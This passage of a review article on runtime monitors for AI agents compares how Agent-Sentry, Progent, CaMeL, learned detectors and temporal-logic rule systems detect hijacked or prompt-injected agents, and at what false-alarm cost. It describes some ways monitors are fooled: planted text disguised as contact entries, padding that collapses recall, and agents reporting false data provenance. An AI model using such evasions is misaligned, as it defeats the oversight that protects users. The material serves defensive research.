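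Sequeira and colleagues give two reasons for the false alarms. First, the original tasks often leave the details to the agent, as in "pay the bill in this file", so all the values in a legitimate action can come from untrusted data. In the large benchmark, most requests contain at least one sensitive value, and the classifier had learned this pattern. Second, the original tasks contain sequences of calls that were new to the system. Users of real assistants often leave such details to the agent, so the first problem is serious for monitors based on provenance.

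Learning from the AgentDojo and AgentDyn traces helped the rules more than it helped XGBoost. These figures come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the system on four fifths of the traces and tests it on the remaining fifth. The XGBoost version also learned from a tenth of the large benchmark, because the AgentDojo and AgentDyn traces included too few benign ones. It allowed between 67% and 71% of benign traces, whether it learned from half of the set or four fifths. It did worst on the shopping assistant, where it allowed only four of 11 benign traces (36.4%).

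The figures of 95.1% and 94.3% come from testing the rules on the same traces they were learned from. An appendix gives the first figure as 95.4%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, repeats both figures when describing Agent-Sentry but doesn't mention how they were tested. The cross-validation figures of 87.1% and 93.2% are better estimates for new runs of the same kind. The difference is mostly in false alarms, which 12.9% of benign runs trigger in cross-validation, compared with 4.9% in the original test.

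The wording of the planted text had little effect on how many attacks the system blocked. It blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% with each of three templates, one of which was just "TODO" followed by the attacker's goal. A detector of suspicious language might have had more trouble with an instruction that plain.

### Comparison with Progent and CaMeL

CaMeL, a defense that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from execution. One language model uses only the user's request to plan how data will flow, and an executor can call tools only as that plan allows. Sequeira and colleagues compared Agent-Sentry with Progent and CaMeL. The table again shows how many benign runs each defense allowed and how many attacks it blocked.

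| Defense | Seconds per run | Large benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 26.60 | Not tested | 31.0% / 99.3% |
| Progent | 4.26 | 69.2% / 97.7% | 93.7% / 88.4% |
| Agent-Sentry, XGBoost, new traces | 4.30 | 96.4% / 96.8% | 69.1% / 91.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, new traces | 5.46 | 89.3% / 95.3% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, same traces | 5.46 | 99.8% / 94.4% | 95.1% / 94.3% |

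In the large benchmark, Progent allowed only 38.9% of benign runs for the office assistant and 9.0% for the travel agent. On the AgentDojo and AgentDyn traces, it allowed more benign runs than either version of Agent-Sentry did on new traces, but blocked fewer attacks. On these traces, Agent-Sentry beat Progent on both measures only when it had already learned from the test traces.

Sequeira and colleagues defend comparing Agent-Sentry with Progent on the traces Agent-Sentry learned from by pointing out that a Progent policy also reflects knowledge of the whole benchmark. The policy's author can inspect the tools and the agent's data before writing it, so a test on new traces is somewhat unfair to Agent-Sentry. But knowing which tools and addresses exist is different from having learned from the labeled test runs, as Agent-Sentry has.

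The comparison with CaMeL is less direct because CaMeL had to carry out the tasks itself with GPT-4o mini, whereas Agent-Sentry and Progent checked recordings of runs that had already succeeded. Some of those recordings came from a second model, which Sequeira and colleagues used for tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed without any defense. CaMeL's 31.0% therefore partly reflects ordinary failures of the language model. CaMeL completed none of the tasks for the three AgentDyn agents because its planner could not produce complete plans for them.

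Fan and colleagues provide a better estimate of how much CaMeL itself reduces task completion. In their AgentDojo tests, GPT-4o mini completed 59.8% of benign tasks without a defense, 30.9% with CaMeL and 46.4% with PACT. Both defenses blocked every attack. On this evidence, the model completes about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without a defense, and checking sources separately for each argument, as PACT does, recovers about half of that loss.

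### How much does the judge do?

On the large benchmark, XGBoost decided 96.1% of actions, the allowlist 0.8% and the judge the remaining 3.1%. The rules decided only 54.0% and left 31.0% to the judge. Without a judge, the XGBoost version allowed 93.7% of benign traces and blocked 96.3% of attacks, not counting the 3.1% of traces it could not decide.

With its tuned instructions, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of benign traces and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about the same as the full system. This makes it hard to say how much accuracy the learned layers add.

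Sequeira and colleagues argue that a judge alone is too fragile. With untuned instructions, the same model, Qwen 3.5-35B, allowed 82.0% of benign traces and blocked 75.5% of attacks. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B, allowed 70.5% and blocked 81.6%. The untuned instructions told the judge that agents usually try to help and that it should not be too paranoid. That advice may partly explain the low score on attacks, so the test probably overstates how much worse a plain but sensible prompt would do.

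The clearer advantage of the learned layers is speed. Each call to the judge takes 1.2 seconds on average, and a typical run has two actions, so sending every action to the judge adds 2.4 seconds. The classifier and allowlist together take less than a hundredth of a second. With XGBoost, the judge handles 3.1% of actions and the average delay is about 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 0.74 seconds with the rules. These averages assume the mix of runs in the large benchmark, and the judge could have to handle more actions when requests are unfamiliar.

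### Who records the source?

In the revised Agent-Sentry, the language model that controls the agent labels each argument with its source when it proposes a call. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can be wrong and that an attacker can influence them. A hijacked agent might label the attacker's address as coming from the user's request, and a misaligned agent might give false sources even without an attacker.

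If the agent reports copying a value from a trusted source, the system checks that the value appears in that source's text. It also searches earlier untrusted data for the value, whatever the agent reported. The judge receives excerpts even from retrievals that the agent did not cite. These checks should catch a false report about a copied email address. They are weaker for values that the agent has rewritten or calculated, because those values may not appear in the original text.

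A program outside the agent could record the sources instead. The first version of Agent-Sentry did this by comparing argument values with earlier text, including approximate matches. In *PACE* (2026), the program that hosts the agent freezes each proposed call and matches its arguments against a record of known values. In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate controller computes the source labels given to a language-model judge. An agent can't simply lie to such a program, but the program still has to infer what happened inside the language model. Fan and colleagues inferred sources on 20 real tools using text matching, hand-written rules and a language model, and were correct only 77.4% of the time. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text can mislead a simple provenance check unless the check ties each value to the lookup that produced it.

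### When the source is trusted but the action is wrong

Even a perfect record of sources can't show that a value is the one the user wanted. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory instead of the manager's. The directory is trustworthy, so a provenance check accepts the address. This error can happen without an attacker, and a misaligned agent could make the same choice deliberately.

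Ameur and colleagues built 50 cases of this kind, and a monitor that checked only provenance accepted all 50. Their system, IntentFlow, also compares each important value with what the user authorized. It blocked all 50 and allowed 50 matching benign tasks. But the benchmark supplied the correct interpretation of each request, which a working system would have to infer. In a separate test with database and service addresses, IntentFlow allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests because it often could not determine which address the user meant.

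On a broader set of 200 attacks, provenance alone let through 50.5% and IntentFlow 12.0%. The 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow all changed the content of a message, event or file. Provenance has trouble catching these because an assistant that summarizes or forwards messages has to copy text from untrusted sources.

Planted text can also influence which action an agent takes without supplying any of the action's arguments. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing information flow in agents, gives the example of a tool call that runs only if an email contains the word "urgent". An attacker can trigger the call by adding the word, but no argument contains anything from the email. The same problem arises if planted text causes the email assistant to delete a message that the user had already named. The message's identifier comes from the user's request, so its provenance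 would match the monitor's specification.

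## Do the reported detection rates hold on new tasks and at realistic attack rates?

Published detection rates usually come from tests where attacks are common and the traces resemble the training traces, but an operator can't count on either condition. For example, Agent-Sentry raised far more false alarms when Sequeira and colleagues applied it to other tasks for the same agents. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on whether the test tasks were in its training data.

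Zavrak's detectors learn from sessions labeled as benign or attacked. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks that involve calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It supplied 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacker changes only the arguments of tool calls in 7% of the attacked sessions, only the tools' responses in 11%, and both in 82%.

Zavrak compared metadata and content as inputs to the same neural network. The metadata are each tool's name, the length of its response, and a hash of its arguments, which is a number that identifies the arguments without revealing their meaning. The content is the text of the arguments and responses, represented as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. The table gives the network's AUROC with each input.

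| Input | Training and test share tasks | Test tasks are new |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

On new tasks, the metadata detector lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, and the content detector lost about a fifth.

### Recognizing the task instead of the attack

A detector can score well without learning anything about attacks if some tasks have a larger share of attacked sessions than others. Suppose a benchmark has 90 attacked and 10 benign sessions of a calendar task, and 50 of each for a file task. A detector that gives every calendar session a score of 0.9 and every file session 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.74, although it only identifies the task, which it can do from the tools used. What it learned about these two tasks would not help it detect attacks on a third.

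RAS-Eval has an average of 47 attacked sessions and eight benign ones per task, so a random split puts dozens of sessions of each task in the training set. Zavrak concludes that the metadata detector had memorized which tools go with which task. The detector may also have memorized the hashes of false file paths, which it could do if every attack on a task substituted the same path.

New tasks make less difference when all the tasks use the same tools. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a detector only on how often each tool occurred in AgentDrift's synthetic traces. Its AUROC was 0.777 with the usual split and 0.788 on new tasks. Each AgentDrift domain has one set of tools for all its tasks, so the tool names are little help in identifying the task.

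### What the content detectors caught

Zavrak's best detector applied XGBoost, a decision-tree method also used in one version of Agent-Sentry, to the content of the calls. On new RAS-Eval tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.975, a recall of 0.927 and a false-positive rate of 0.071. It used only the average and maximum of the embeddings over each session, so it ignored the order of the calls. Neural networks that also used the links between calls reached an AUROC of at most 0.917. However, RAS-Eval's attacks mostly change the content of the calls and not the sequence of tools, so the dataset favors detectors that use content.

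Results were much weaker on ATBench, a set of 999 sessions with 2,084 different tools. About half of the sessions were attacked. XGBoost's AUROC was 0.758, and it caught 64.3% of attacks and raised an alarm on 27.4% of benign sessions. Most ATBench sessions have only two or three calls, and Zavrak considers the attacks subtler. When Zavrak pooled both datasets with 832 more benign sessions, the AUROC rose to 0.986. But the extra sessions came from a different agent framework, so the detector may have learned to recognize where a session came from, which would be the same mistake as recognizing its task.

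Recall also depended on what the attacker had changed. In one test of the best neural network, recall was 0.869 when both arguments and responses were false and 0.818 when only the responses were. When only the arguments were false, as they would be if an attacker redirected an email to their own address, recall fell to 0.368 (21 of 57 attacks detected).

Zavrak also tested whether pretraining a neural network on benign sessions, before training it on labeled ones, improves detection, and found that it did not. With all the RAS-Eval labels, the AUROC was 0.939 with pretraining and 0.944 without it. With a tenth of the labels, it was 0.686 with pretraining and 0.800 without it. These results don't support the idea that plenty of benign traces can make up for a shortage of labels. They also don't show how well a monitor would do with normal traces alone, since the network still learned from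 labeled attacks afterwards.

The study's scores are limited evidence of how well a runtime monitor would work, for two reasons. The detectors judge a session only after it has ended, so they could help an investigator but could not stop a tool call. Also, all the RAS-Eval attacks target one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the benign sessions come from eight models, so a detector that reads content may partly be recognizing GLM-4-Flash's writing style. Zavrak could not identify the model from metadata. Comparing attacked and benign sessions from GLM-4-Flash alone would settle the question for content, but the dataset has too few benign ones.

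### From one benchmark to another

A new benchmark differs in more than its tasks, and detectors trained on one benchmark can fail on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's attacks are detectable, but what the detectors learned from AgentDrift did not help detect them.

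One of the five detectors, which used only the words in each trace, had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. One of its best clues on AgentDrift was the string "2026", which occurred in 74% of benign training traces and 5% of attacked ones because the program that generated the traces used different templates for the two kinds. Within AgentDojo, a rule that matched five fixed phrases from the planted instructions had an AUROC of 0.998, but real attackers have no reason to use those phrases.

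One detector, AlignmentCheck from Meta's LlamaFirewall package, did work on both benchmarks. It uses a prompt to have a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With Llama 3.3, its AUROC was 0.856 on AgentDrift and 0.930 on AgentDojo. It was not trained on traces from either benchmark, but Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the AgentDojo score.

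### When hijacked sessions are rare

In RAS-Eval, 86% of sessions are attacked. An operator might instead have 10,000 sessions, 10 of them hijacked. If Zavrak's XGBoost detector kept its recall of 0.927 and its false-positive rate of 0.071, it would catch about nine of the hijacked sessions and raise about 709 false alarms on the other 9,990. Its precision would be 9.27 / (9.27 + 709.3), or 1.3%.

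More generally, if a share π of sessions is hijacked, r is the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| Hijacked sessions in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,630 (as in RAS-Eval) | 8,000 | 97 | 0.988 |
| 1,000 | 927 | 639 | 0.592 |
| 200 | 185 | 696 | 0.210 |
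| 10 | 9 | 709 | 0.013 |

Half of the alarms are true when πr = (1 − π)f, meaning that the detector flags as many hijacked sessions as benign ones. If 10 in 10,000 sessions are hijacked, this requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0009, and the detector's rate is more than 75 times as high. A higher alarm threshold would reduce both false alarms and recall, but Zavrak's tests are too small to measure by how much. Each test contained only about 120 benign sessions, so even one false alarm gives a rate of about 0.008, well above 0.0009.

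Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says that researchers still have no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be. Studies of agents have the same weakness. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of trace detectors, including those of TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry, DriftNet and Zavrak. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

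Abbasi and colleagues then calculated precision for a 2% attack rate. A simple detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Its precision was 0.117 when the benign traces were ordinary ones and 0.039 when they were all "hard negatives", harmless traces that are easy to mistake for attacks. AlignmentCheck's own decisions had a precision of 0.096 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 and 0.320 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only 0.054 on AgentDrift with Claude.

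The true share of hijacked sessions is unknown, and one in a thousand is only an assumption. *StepShield* (2026), a study of how early detectors catch rogue agents, treats 8.1% as realistic. Its language-model judge has a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so its precision is about 0.60 if 8.1% of sessions are hijacked, but would be 0.017 if one in a thousand are.

Planted instructions appear to be rare on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched 1.2 billion archived web pages and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of them, about eight in a million. Email may be more dangerous, because an attacker can write directly to the assistant's user instead of waiting for the agent to find a page. An attack also succeeds only if the agent obeys the planted text. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests, commissioned by Anthropic,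 in which the share of attacks that succeeded without extra safeguards ranged from an average of 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models to 19% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So if an operator switches to a model that resists attacks better, successful attacks become rarer and the same monitor's precision falls.

Low precision can also reduce recall if a person has to review the alarms. Anthropic also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts.

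### How often will a benign trace be new?

A monitor that learns from normal traces raises a false alarm when a benign trace doesn't fit the behavior it learned. An operator can estimate the false alarm rate from recorded benign traces alone, before turning the monitor on.

Call two traces the same type if they have the same sequence of symbols after abstraction. The Good–Turing estimate, which *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) describes for samples of any kind, is

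chance that the next trace is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / n,

where n is the number of recorded traces and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. To see why, take one trace out of the recordings and ask whether it would have been new to the rest. It would if no other trace has its type, which is true of exactly N₁ of the n traces.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 recorded benign runs are each the only one of their type. Then about 12% of new benign runs will be of an unseen type, and a monitor that flagged every unseen type would raise about 1,200 false alarms on the 10,000 sessions above. For that monitor to reach a false-positive rate of 0.0009, only about nine of every 10,000 recorded runs could be the only one of their type.

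The operator can also use the estimate to see how many more false alarms to expect from a finer abstraction. If the operator adds the recipient's address to the "send" symbol, every first email to a customer becomes a one-off type, so N₁ and the expected number of false alarms both rise. The operator can compute N₁ for several abstractions from the same recordings and compare them.

Each of the five email traces has its own type, so the estimate is 5/5, and every new trace should be unfamiliar. A state machine does better than a list of known types because it accepts traces that nobody recorded. To estimate its false-positive rate, we can remove each email trace in turn, learn the k-tails machine from the other four, and check whether it accepts the missing one. With k = 1, the machine rejects all five, so the estimated rate is 100%. With k = 0, it rejects only "read, delete", since no other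 trace contains a deletion, so the estimated rate is 20%. However, the k = 0 machine's envelope also includes a send on its own.

With so few traces, such estimates are rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is about 0.61/n. For 1,000 traces, this is a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, which is too large to confirm a rate of 0.0009. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) warns that a small sample may contain no one-off types by chance, which makes it look complete when it isn't. The estimate also assumes that future sessions come from the same mix of users and requests as the recordings.

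For ordinary software, Cohen and Maoz's *Have we seen enough traces?* examines when a set of traces is large enough to trust the specification mined from it. For k-tails, Tel Aviv University's *XLOG* project calls a set of traces "k-complete" if no further trace from the system would change the learned machine, and estimates how likely this is. With k = 1, the five email traces are not k-complete if the assistant can produce "read, read, delete", because that trace would change the machine.

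### False alarms in live use

Reports from live deployments are rare. The most detailed is *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitoring system at Uber that covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model screens every session, and another investigates the suspicious ones with access to company policies, tool source code and descriptions of known attacks. The system doesn't learn a model of normal behavior.

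On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built themselves, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 benign tasks. In live use, Uber's analysts labeled 49% of the system's alerts as false. Another 17% were correct but harmless, mostly from the company's own security testers, and 34% were real problems, most often exposed passwords or access keys. Many of the false alerts came from long sessions in which an agent analyzed a large body of code.

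These results are compatible because, with no false alarms on 260 benign tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1% (at 95% confidence), or about 115 false alarms a day at Uber. Li and colleagues don't report the number of alerts, so outsiders can't calculate the live false-positive rate. The live recall is also unknown. The analysts' labels don't show how precise the system is at detecting hijacked agents, since most of the real problems involved exposed credentials.

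Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-positive rates on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. Auto mode uses a language model to check a coding agent's actions before they run. A quick first check would have blocked 8.5% of benign calls, and a slower second check of the flagged calls reduced this to 0.4%. However, with the second check, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

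The 0.4% false alarm rate applies to single calls, so the rate for whole sessions is higher. If errors were independent, a session with 25 checked calls would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked call, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

How many false alarms an operator can accept also depends on what happens after an alarm. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore usually leads to a single retry. At Uber, each alert takes up an analyst's time, as each alarm did in Legunsen and colleagues' study of Java software.

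### What would a fair test need?

A fair test would use different tasks for training and testing, and include new tools in some test sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a neural network that reads call sequences, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The benign and attacked sessions should come from the same language models and tasks. If a simple word-based detector scores almost perfectly, the dataset probably contains something, such as the string "2026", that reveals which sessions were attacked.

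The benign sessions should be real work, including work that looks suspicious, and there should be many more of them than usual. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.0009, a detector would have to judge about 3,300 independent benign sessions with no false alarms. *AgentShield* (2026), a system that sets traps for hijacked agents, used 485 benign runs, which is a large number for this field. But these were 97 tasks run five times each, so they were not independent. Even 485 independent runs with no false alarms could not rule out a false-positive rate of about 0.8%.

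Researchers should fix the alarm threshold before the test and report precision at several attack rates, or the number of alarms per day. They should also vary whatever an attacker controls. AgentDrift's attacked traces tend to have short tool results, and some detectors learned to rely on this. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text, the recall of their simple detector fell from 0.771 to 0.033. For a runtime monitor, researchers also have to record whether the alarm came before the harmful call, because a score for a finished session can't show this.

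Benchmarks can't replace a trial on live traffic, in which the monitor raises alarms without blocking anything and analysts label the alarms. Such a trial measures precision well but recall badly. In the example with 10 hijacked sessions in 10,000, an analyst would have to read about 12,700 sessions without an alarm to find one hijacked session that the detector missed. Staging attacks in the live system is a more practical way to measure recall. Uber did this on a small scale with an internal hacking exercise and a copy of a known attack, in which a support ticket carried hidden instructions to steal credentials. Its monitor detected both.

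## How do learned specifications compare with rules written in advance?

A specification learned from traces reflects only what the agent has done, while a rule based on what someone wants the agent to do can also cover situations that have never occurred. Suppose the email assistant gains a tool that forwards the whole mailbox to another account. No recorded run uses the tool, so a monitor learned from the five traces flags every use, even one that the user requests. A person can write a rule in advance that requires the user's confirmation before forwarding, which allows legitimate uses and blocks theft from the first time the tool is used.

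The right behavior also depends on the request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money. Using it is appropriate if the user wants to refund somebody, but theft if the user only asked for a summary of the inbox. A model learned from a mix of such runs accepts payments in both cases unless its symbols include the request. A fixed written rule has the same weakness, so Sapien writes a new policy for each request.

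### A rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. Kekatos and colleagues use a version that can also refer to data and clock time. One of their rules suits the email assistant:

□ ∀r (send(r) → ◆ known(r))

Here □ means "at every step", ∀r means "for every address r", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier step". So the agent may send to an address only if the address is already known. An address becomes known when a tool result lists it in a field for contacts, senders or meeting participants, but not when it appears only in the body of a message.

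The monitor keeps a set of known addresses and uses it to detect violations of the rule, written send(r) ∧ ¬◆ known(r). Suppose the assistant reads a message from a new customer, and the body contains an instruction to write to an attacker. The monitor adds the customer's address to the set but not the attacker's. It then accepts a reply to the customer and flags an email to the attacker, although neither address occurs in any earlier run. The monitor also flags an email to an address that the user typed into the request, because the rule counts only addresses from tool results as known. To allow such emails, the operator would have to add the request as a source of known addresses.

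A state machine is enough to check a rule that ignores data. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, translate rules into such machines for their monitor, ContrAgent. For "no delete comes after a send", the machine only has to track whether a send has occurred in the run. The k-tails method learns machines of the same form, but they accept only sequences that the method derived from the traces, while a machine built from a written rule accepts every sequence that the rule doesn't forbid.

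### Five general rules on recorded attacks

In a study from October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that don't depend on knowing a particular agent. They wrote five, each of which requires an approval before one type of risky action:

- deleting or canceling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending or sharing data
- operating a device or changing a setting

The rules were tested by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, without running an agent. On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). They also flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) in STAC, a benchmark whose attacks consist of tool calls that each look harmless on their own.

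These results are weak evidence for temporal logic, because users in the AgentDojo recordings write one message at the start and never get a chance to approve anything. The rules therefore flag every call of a risky type, and a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where users and attackers both move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. Approvals are more common where users can reply. In 52.5% of runs in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

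The study divides policies into four classes by the information they need.

| What the policy needs | Example | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The current call only | Flag every payment | The five general rules mostly reduced to this |
| Relations to earlier data | Send only to a known address | Fewer false alarms, slightly fewer detections |
| Time limits | Share data only within 24 hours of consent | Untestable on these attacks, because the recordings have no times |
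| The meaning of text | Send no harmful advice | About 29% of STAC cases, beyond the reach of these rules |

Kekatos and colleagues don't count how many attacks need each class. In their results, checking the current call was enough for nearly all the detections by the five general rules. The results don't show that such checks can separate attacks from ordinary work. In R-Judge, a collection of labeled agent records, most unsafe cases depend on the meaning of text. The general rules caught only 23.6% of them and flagged 16.3% of the safe records.

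Earlier data can reduce a rule's false alarms, as the known-address rule shows. On AgentDojo's office tasks, a rule that flagged every outgoing email or share caught 42.5% of successful attacks and flagged 15.2% of benign runs. Flagging only those sent to unknown addresses lowered these figures to 39.2% and 10.9%. This removed only two false alarms in 46 benign runs, but the same change removed 37 across 1,376 benign office runs by many models. A similar rule for payments had a larger effect, removing 75 false alarms in 700 benign banking runs.

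The rule is only as reliable as the fields it uses. A planted line formatted like a contact entry suppressed 99% of its correct alarms. Tying each address to the lookup that produced it prevented this without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

A written rule can be much more precise if its author knows the agent. In Sequeira and colleagues' test on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Progent's agent-specific policies flagged about 6% of benign runs. They flagged fewer than Agent-Sentry's learned rules did on new traces, but they also blocked fewer attacks.

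### Rules from the agent's instructions

An agent's instructions already contain many rules, and *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a program that extracts them. A language model reads the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, then lists explicit requirements such as the order of tool calls and the permitted arguments. It also predicts a plan from the user's task. Further language-model calls compare a finished trace with these requirements and give it scores from 0 to 100.

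The test used 424 traces from τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The benchmark mainly scores the outcome. In one run, an agent canceled the right duplicate flights and got full marks. AgentPex found that the agent had not looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. The agent had also written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid.

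Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. Many violations were minor, such as writing to the customer while calling a tool, which made up 449 of the 723 violations in all the Claude runs. Others were more serious, such as the seven times o4-mini skipped a required identity check.

The forbidden combination of text and a tool call occurred in 128 of 140 Claude traces, so a specification miner would probably have classified it as normal, like the manager's tool calls in Fournier and colleagues' team of agents.

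Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 violations that AgentPex reported in the phone-company tasks, and all 13 were real. With so few checks, the true share of false reports could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Reviewers checked only two traces that AgentPex had passed, which is too few to estimate recall. One of AgentPex's scores predicted failed outcomes with an AUROC of 0.680, but that figure doesn't measure how well AgentPex detects violations, because a run can break a rule and still succeed.

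Checking a trace took an average of nine language-model calls, 139 seconds and about two cents. That is cheap enough for audits but too slow for approving individual tool calls.

### What enforcement achieves and costs

An agent can ignore a rule in its instructions, but a monitor can block the call that breaks it. Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches in seven customer-service settings with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the rules, the agent completed 91% of permitted tasks but correctly refused only 32% of forbidden ones. Adding the rules to the prompt raised correct refusals to 94% but cut completion of permitted tasks to 64%. With ContrAgent enforcing the rules from outside the agent, correct refusals were 98% and completion of permitted tasks was 90%.

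*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks calls before they run and makes the model try again if a call would break a rule. If the model's internals are accessible, Agent-C can do this while the model is still writing the call. One rule requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. *Soteria* combines its monitor with a planner that checks a whole plan against the rules before the agent starts. The table compares models running with each system to the same models running without it.

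| Test | Runs that broke no rule, without | With | Tasks completed within the rules, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C, airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Soteria, shop, Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7% | 100% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Soteria, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 100% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria, files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8% | 100% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

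The scores of 100% follow from the design, since both systems block any call that would break a rule. The scores don't show that the rules are right. Soteria's developers corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing their results.

Much of Soteria's gain in completed tasks comes from planning. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate was 34% without Soteria, 50% with its planner alone and 60% with both the planner and the monitor. On the file and document tasks, Opus completed 30.2% without Soteria if violations are ignored and 18.6% with it, so following the rules meant completing fewer tasks.

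Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 shop tasks in which a customer tries to make the agent break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of them without Agent-C and in none with it. In ordinary tasks with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, but lowered it from $0.97 to $0.43 for the file and document tasks, where a plan avoided wasted steps.

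How a monitor responds to a violation also affects compliance. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven models on artificial arithmetic workflows. Blocking a call with a warning, but accepting it if the agent repeated it, improved the compliance scores of five models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.596 to 0.867. Ending the run after repeated violations of the same rule lowered that model's score to 0.530, because it had no chance to recover. Three of the seven models scored lowest under this stricter setting (Elkoussy and Perez write four, but the count is three by their reported scores).

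Sapien's policies are closer to a learned envelope, because they block everything outside the permitted sequences, but they don't require past runs. A language model writes each policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads any outside data. A policy might be "read the inbox, then send one email", with the condition that the recipient is the sender of a message the agent has read. If a request refers to outside instructions, such as a to-do list, Sapien writes that part of the policy after the agent fetches them.

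Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether any permitted sequence of calls could achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83% to 87%. Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attacks use tools that the task needs. On that benchmark, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, and the list ruled out 32.4%. More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text, usually text the agent wrote.

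With a policy, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. Some policies were too literal. One required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had only "London Luxury". The average task took 66 to 144 seconds, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy, and most of the extra time went to writing the policy.

### The case for mining

Most of these systems depend on someone knowing the rules and encoding them correctly. For *Soteria*, a language model drafted rules from policy documents, and the developers checked the drafts by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 to 41 formulas. That is not much work, but an office that has never written down its procedures has no document to start from. Its agent's traces may be the best record of how the work is usually done.

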